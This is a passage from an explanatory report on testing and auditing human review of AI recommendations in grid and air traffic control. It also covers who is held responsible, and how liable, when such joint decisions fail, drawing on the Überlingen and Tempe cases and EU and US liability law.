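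Operators in both rooms approve 99 per cent of plans. In the careful room, they override 80 of the 100 wrong plans and 20 right ones, which raises accuracy to 99.6 per cent. In the other, they approve almost everything unread and override 100 plans for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a dislike of one substation. Only one of those 100 plans happens to be wrong, so accuracy falls to 98 per cent.

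Further data, invented here like the rest of the example, can separate them.

| | Careful room | Rubber-stamping room |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that were justified | 80 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Wrong plans among the approvals | 20 of 9,900 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Approvals preceded by a call to the substation | 97% | 6% |
| Typical review time for a routine plan | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Typical review time for a plan that relies on an old entry | 4 minutes | 12 seconds |
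| Inserted errors corrected in a trial | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

An auditor with little time should check the overrides first. In a random sample of ten overrides, about eight would be justified in the careful room and probably none in the rubber-stamping room. Auditing approvals is much less efficient, because even a sample of 100 would contain no wrong plans about 37 per cent of the time in the rubber-stamping room and about 82 per cent of the time in the careful one.

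To tell whether an override was justified, engineers have to simulate the tool's rejected plan on the network as it really was, using repair records corrected after the event. If they use the uncorrected records, an outdated entry that led to a flawed plan will also make that plan look sound in the simulation. The log must therefore keep the plan, the data behind it and the operator's final action. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person took.

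Review time is better evidence that an operator skipped a check than that they made one. An operator who takes 12 seconds cannot have phoned a substation, but one who takes four minutes may have been dealing with another alarm. A more useful sign is whether operators spend longer on doubtful plans than on routine ones. If managers set a minimum review time, operators may just wait before clicking, and review time will no longer show who skipped the check.

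*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining rejections, the reasons for them and the time spent on reviews, as well as reviewing individual cases. It warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. Operators might correct only the trivial errors, or a poor tool might make errors that anyone would notice. Engineers should also search the grid's own measurements for overloads that the tool never reported.

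### Three layers of oversight in air traffic control

Operators see one recommendation at a time, so other people have to look for patterns across them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a template for documenting who does what, and applies it to an example from air traffic control. The AI there predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of collisions and recommends new flight paths. The paper divides oversight of it into three layers.

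| Layer | Who | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Each prediction and alert, compared with radar and other sources | Accept, modify or override it, ask a pilot or colleague, or switch a function off |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers | Accepted and rejected recommendations, error patterns and incidents | Redesign or retrain the system, or switch to a backup |
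| Compliance | Compliance officers and auditors | Audit results, incident reports and missing evidence | Demand evidence, order corrections or suspend the system |

In the overloaded-line example, an operator who finds an outdated entry at Mill Road can reject the plan that relied on it. An engineer needs a log of which entries each plan relied on to find twelve such errors in a month and fix the way repair crews report their work. Gaube and colleagues similarly want air traffic systems to record intermediate steps, such as wind estimates, so that experts can trace why a prediction was wrong.

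Letting controllers modify recommendations complicates the measurements. If a controller changes the suggested altitude but keeps the turn, the log might record this as either an approval or an override. The company should score modified plans by their result, as in the trial.

Air traffic control has strong safeguards outside the AI. According to Gaube and colleagues, most organisations use a change only after several weeks of simulation without an incident, and many have basic backup systems that let all aircraft land. Their case is a worked example, not a study of a particular control centre. It measures success mainly by the number and severity of safety incidents, and secondarily by late arrivals. Incidents are too rare to show whether controllers catch the AI's errors, and weeks of simulation can show this only if the AI makes errors during them. The centre would already be logging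 accepted and rejected recommendations, so it could also insert errors and measure *c* and *f* with little extra work.

### Limits and triggers

A company should set its limits before it sees any trial results. Suppose the overloaded-line tool produces 10 plans in every 10,000 that would cause a blackout if approved, and the company's safety case allows two. Operators then have to correct at least 80 per cent of these dangerous errors. If they correct 14 out of 14 in a trial, the company has reasonable support for assuming that they can. If they miss any, it should not rely on that assumption, even if the approval rate looks good.

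The right response to a poor result depends on why operators missed the error. Gaube and colleagues distinguish among unavailable, unnoticed and misinterpreted information. Training may help with misinterpretation, but it cannot make up for unavailable information. The limits below are illustrative.

| What the company finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| An operator misses an inserted error that most colleagues catch | Discusses it without blame, and lets the operator practise and try again within a month |
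| Operators correct fewer than half of one kind of error | Redesigns the screen or adds a source of information, then repeats the trial |
| Operators skip the call to the substation in more than 5 per cent of approvals | Finds out whether staffing, the telephone or the rule is at fault |
| A trial does not support the correction rate in the safety case | Returns to redispatch until a new trial does |
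| An operator approves a real plan that could have caused a blackout | Suspends the tool and investigates |
| The provider updates the tool, or the company changes the database behind it | Repeats the trial of dangerous errors before relying on review again |

Any action triggered by an individual operator's results has to be mild because chance alone will sometimes trigger it. If every operator has a correction rate of 0.7 and sees three inserted errors a year, the chance that a particular operator misses all three is 2.7 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 20 operators does is 42 per cent. EU rules require extra training for airport security officers who score below a threshold, which is easier to justify when each score is based on hundreds of images.

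A company will also be tempted to explain away a bad result, particularly after it has paid for the tool and cut staff because of it. The template for air traffic control separates compliance staff from operations and lets the compliance staff suspend a system. A grid company should do the same, and give the decision to suspend a tool to someone whose budget does not depend on keeping it in service.

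## Who is responsible when a joint decision fails

When an operator approves a faulty switching plan and a city loses power, the log records who approved the plan, but probably not who bought the AI tool, who decided that one operator per shift was enough, or who let the outage database go out of date.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame tends to settle on the person nearest the failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", an operator with little control over a system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

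Elish's argument starts from a mismatch between automation, which takes over much of the control, and rules that leave responsibility with the person. In the United States, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Certification makes the mismatch worse. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, although people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the handover fails, officially only the pilot can have failed.

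News coverage assigns blame early. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct reading of the water level they needed, and the substitute reading was misleading. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

Elish does not think operators are blamed after every accident. When software faults in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the faults, and investigators had already traced them by the time the story came out. The argument also concerns public blame more than legal liability, and a few selected accidents can't show how common the pattern is.

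Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society. Defenders of named human responsibility would go further, arguing that people take more care if they will have to answer for a decision, and that victims need someone to hold to account. The evidence that accountability makes people more careful is mixed, because making pilots accountable in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. The argument about victims is stronger, but it doesn't settle who should be named, since a manager might do as well as an operator.

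### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were flying on crossing paths at the same altitude over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, employed by the Swiss company Skyguide, was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the two collided.

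| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb" advice, and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
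| 13 | The Boeing's crew radios that it is descending on TCAS advice |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS instructions alone would probably have kept them apart. The controller's would have taken the Tupolev below a level Boeing, and TCAS would have sent one aircraft up and the other down. The controller could not see what TCAS was advising.

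The BFU identifies two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against TCAS advice. It also identifies systemic causes. The international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and Skyguide's management had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested.

Some press coverage fits Elish's account. RFE/RL (2004) reported that the investigators had found a controller "to blame". But FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the investigators criticised Skyguide most widely.

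The criminal case held more senior staff responsible. Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter, according to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022). In September 2007, the court gave three managers suspended one-year prison sentences and the leader of that night's maintenance project a suspended fine. It acquitted the other four, including the controller who had been resting, partly because working alone in light traffic was common practice.

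This outcome shows that a court can hold people other than the operator responsible, but it is limited evidence because the controller on duty could not stand trial. A man who had lost family in the collision killed him in 2004. Had he lived, prosecutors might have charged him too. Prosecutors did not charge the head of Skyguide, on the grounds that he had no "direct responsibility" and did not know how the organisation was working in practice. If not knowing protects the most senior person, executives have a reason not to find out about working practices such as how many controllers are awake at night.

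### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system. According to Bus & Motorcoach News, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road because her phone was distracting her. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, or reduce the impact. The investigators also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little about their complacency.

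Uber had made several of the decisions that left safety entirely to the driver. Its engineers had disabled the car's original automatic braking, and five months before the crash it had cut the number of test drivers per car from two to one, according to Streetsblog USA. Fortune (2019) reports that the software was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

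Elish recounts that within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. In 2019, a prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

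The Tempe crash supports only half of Elish's argument that blame falls on people who had little control. The driver did have control, because she had the time and the means to brake. But the company had left her alone with a long, dull monitoring task, which people do badly, and only she faced criminal charges. Her conviction may persuade other test drivers to put their phones away, though it does much less to persuade companies to keep a second driver.

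Someone should answer for failures like these, as defenders of named responsibility argue, but naming a person improves safety only if that person could have prevented the failure. At Überlingen, the people who could have prevented it included the managers who set night staffing levels. Skyguide and Uber both reached settlements, so the victims' families did not need an individual's conviction to receive compensation.

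### Product liability in the European Union

Companies usually pay compensation, and European law on it is changing. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

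A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. The provider of the overloaded-line tool might argue that the tool's plan was correct for the data it received. A claimant could reply that outage databases are often out of date, and that operators foreseeably come to trust a tool that is nearly always right.

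The provider cannot use the operator's approval to reduce what it owes an injured person. A manufacturer remains liable for all the damage when a defect and a third party's act together cause it, though it may recover a share from the third party under national law. The provider cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract, but it and the infrastructure company can usually agree how to split the cost.

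The European Union has also made defects easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which for an AI tool would include logs and test results. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. This could apply to a high-risk tool whose screen did not meet the AI Act's oversight requirements, but not to a tool outside the high-risk class. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

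These rules cover much less than the full cost of a blackout. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, lost personal data, and damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. A family could claim for food spoiled in its freezer, but a restaurant could not. A court might also decide that a software defect is too remote from an injury, for example when the defect affects an operator's decision, a line trips, and someone breaks a hip on a dark street.

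A grid company can count as the manufacturer if it develops a tool for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's tool and puts it into service. Electricity also counts as a product. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a local grid company liable under the older law after excess voltage damaged household appliances. That reasoning applies more easily to a harmful surge than to a blackout, when no electricity arrives.

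### National implementation

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

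Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

The delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts in a country that has missed the deadline must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who loses out may have a claim against the state. National laws will also differ. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but Finland does not allow this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have also drafted a lower threshold for the presumptions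 that help claimants, which may conflict with the directive.

### The withdrawn AI liability proposal

Product liability doesn't cover a company that uses a sound tool carelessly. The European Commission tried to make claims against such companies easier with an AI liability directive, which it proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output.

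However, the proposal would have done little in the case of the overloaded line. Its preamble excluded cases in which AI only gave advice and a person then acted on it, because a claimant could trace the damage to the human act. Elish criticises a similar assumption. The human act is easy to trace, but the reason for it may lie in the tool, the database or the number of staff on duty.

Politicians disagree about whether to revive the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. The AI Act leaves compensation to other laws, so it is only a partial answer. Until the EU agrees on new rules, claims against a careless user depend on each country's ordinary law of fault.

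### Managers' duties and American negligence

EU cybersecurity law comes closer to addressing the gap that protected Skyguide's head. Under the NIS2 Directive of 2022, the management of an essential company, which includes most large energy and water companies, must approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures and take training. National law must allow managers to be held liable when the company breaches these duties. As a last resort, authorities can ask for a chief executive to be temporarily banned from managing the company.

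Executives can hardly claim they didn't know about measures they had to approve and oversee. But NIS2 concerns the security of networks and information systems. It would probably apply if an attacker altered the outage database or a botched update corrupted it. It is poorly suited to cases where a repair crew forgot to report a line, and it does not require managers to find out whether operators catch an AI's errors.

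In the United States, a claimant normally has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. State law governs most such claims. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so claimants tend to sue the infrastructure company instead of the individual operator.

Judges sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

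*B* < *PL*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose phoning the substation would prevent a blackout costing $10 million in 5 of every 10,000 plans. Each call is then worth $5,000 on average and costs about $4 of an operator's time. A company that left its operators no time to phone would struggle to defend that decision, even if other companies did the same.

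American utilities have strong protection from liability for outages. Their regulated terms of service often exclude it unless the company was grossly negligent. Courts may also limit who can sue. After the 1977 New York blackout, a tenant who had fallen on a dark staircase sued the power company, Con Edison. New York's highest court ruled in 1985 that the company owed him no duty, because the landlord was its customer for the staircase lighting. A jury in another case had already found Con Edison grossly negligent over the same blackout.

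### The operator approves a wrong plan

Suppose a vendor supplies the overloaded-line tool to a European grid company in 2027. The tool recommends opening the coupler at Mill Road, but the database wrongly lists the east line as in service. The operator approves the plan without phoning, the west line trips, and part of the city loses power. A resident falls in the dark and breaks a hip.

The operator mainly risks dismissal and, in a serious case, prosecution. The company faces claims for negligence, and the provider faces claims for a defective product. The table shows how particular facts would probably affect each party. National laws differ, and no court has yet decided such a case.

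| Fact | Operator | Infrastructure company | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills covered outdated entries | Weaker, having known what to check | Stronger, if operators could follow the training at work | Little change |
| No training on outdated entries | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker if its instructions did not mention the problem |
| Eight spare minutes and a working telephone | Weaker | Stronger | Little change |
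| 30 seconds, or too many alerts to check | Much stronger | Much weaker, having relied on an impossible check | Weaker if it sold the tool for such conditions |
| The provider knew of the defect and told nobody | Stronger | Stronger, unless it should have found the defect itself | Much weaker |
| The provider warned the company, which did not tell its operators | Stronger | Much weaker | Stronger, but still liable if the tool was defective |
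| The log shows a warning about the east line and approval 12 seconds later | Weaker, unless everyone worked that way | Weaker if such approvals were routine | Stronger, because the screen showed the danger |
| The log records only the approval | At risk of taking the blame alone | Less able to show what it did right | Less able to rebut a presumed defect |

The facts matter most in combination. An operator would deserve much of the blame for a 12-second approval if they had practised this exact failure, had eight minutes to spare and ignored a clear warning that colleagues always checked. But if that operator had 96 alerts to check in the shift and colleagues phoned before only 6 per cent of approvals, the same approval would be evidence against the company.

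If the tool was defective and her injury counts as damage it caused, the resident can claim the full amount from the provider without waiting for the companies to settle their shares. Suppose such claims total €2 million and a court attributes 60 per cent of the responsibility to the grid company. The provider pays the €2 million and can then seek €1.2 million from the grid company, if national law and their contract allow it. If the tool was not defective, the resident has to prove that the grid company was at fault.

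Tests of oversight can count for or against the company in court. If its operators corrected 14 out of 14 of the tool's dangerous errors in a test, the company has evidence that it was reasonable to rely on them. If they corrected 3 out of 14 and managers kept the tool in service, the claimant's lawyers have evidence that the managers knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against testing, which would leave the operators' weaknesses undiscovered until an accident.

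Courts can counter this incentive by treating a failure to test as negligence in itself. A company can also name an executive to decide, based on the trial results, whether the tool may enter service, and record the reasons for the decision. After a blackout, the records would then identify that executive as well as the operator.
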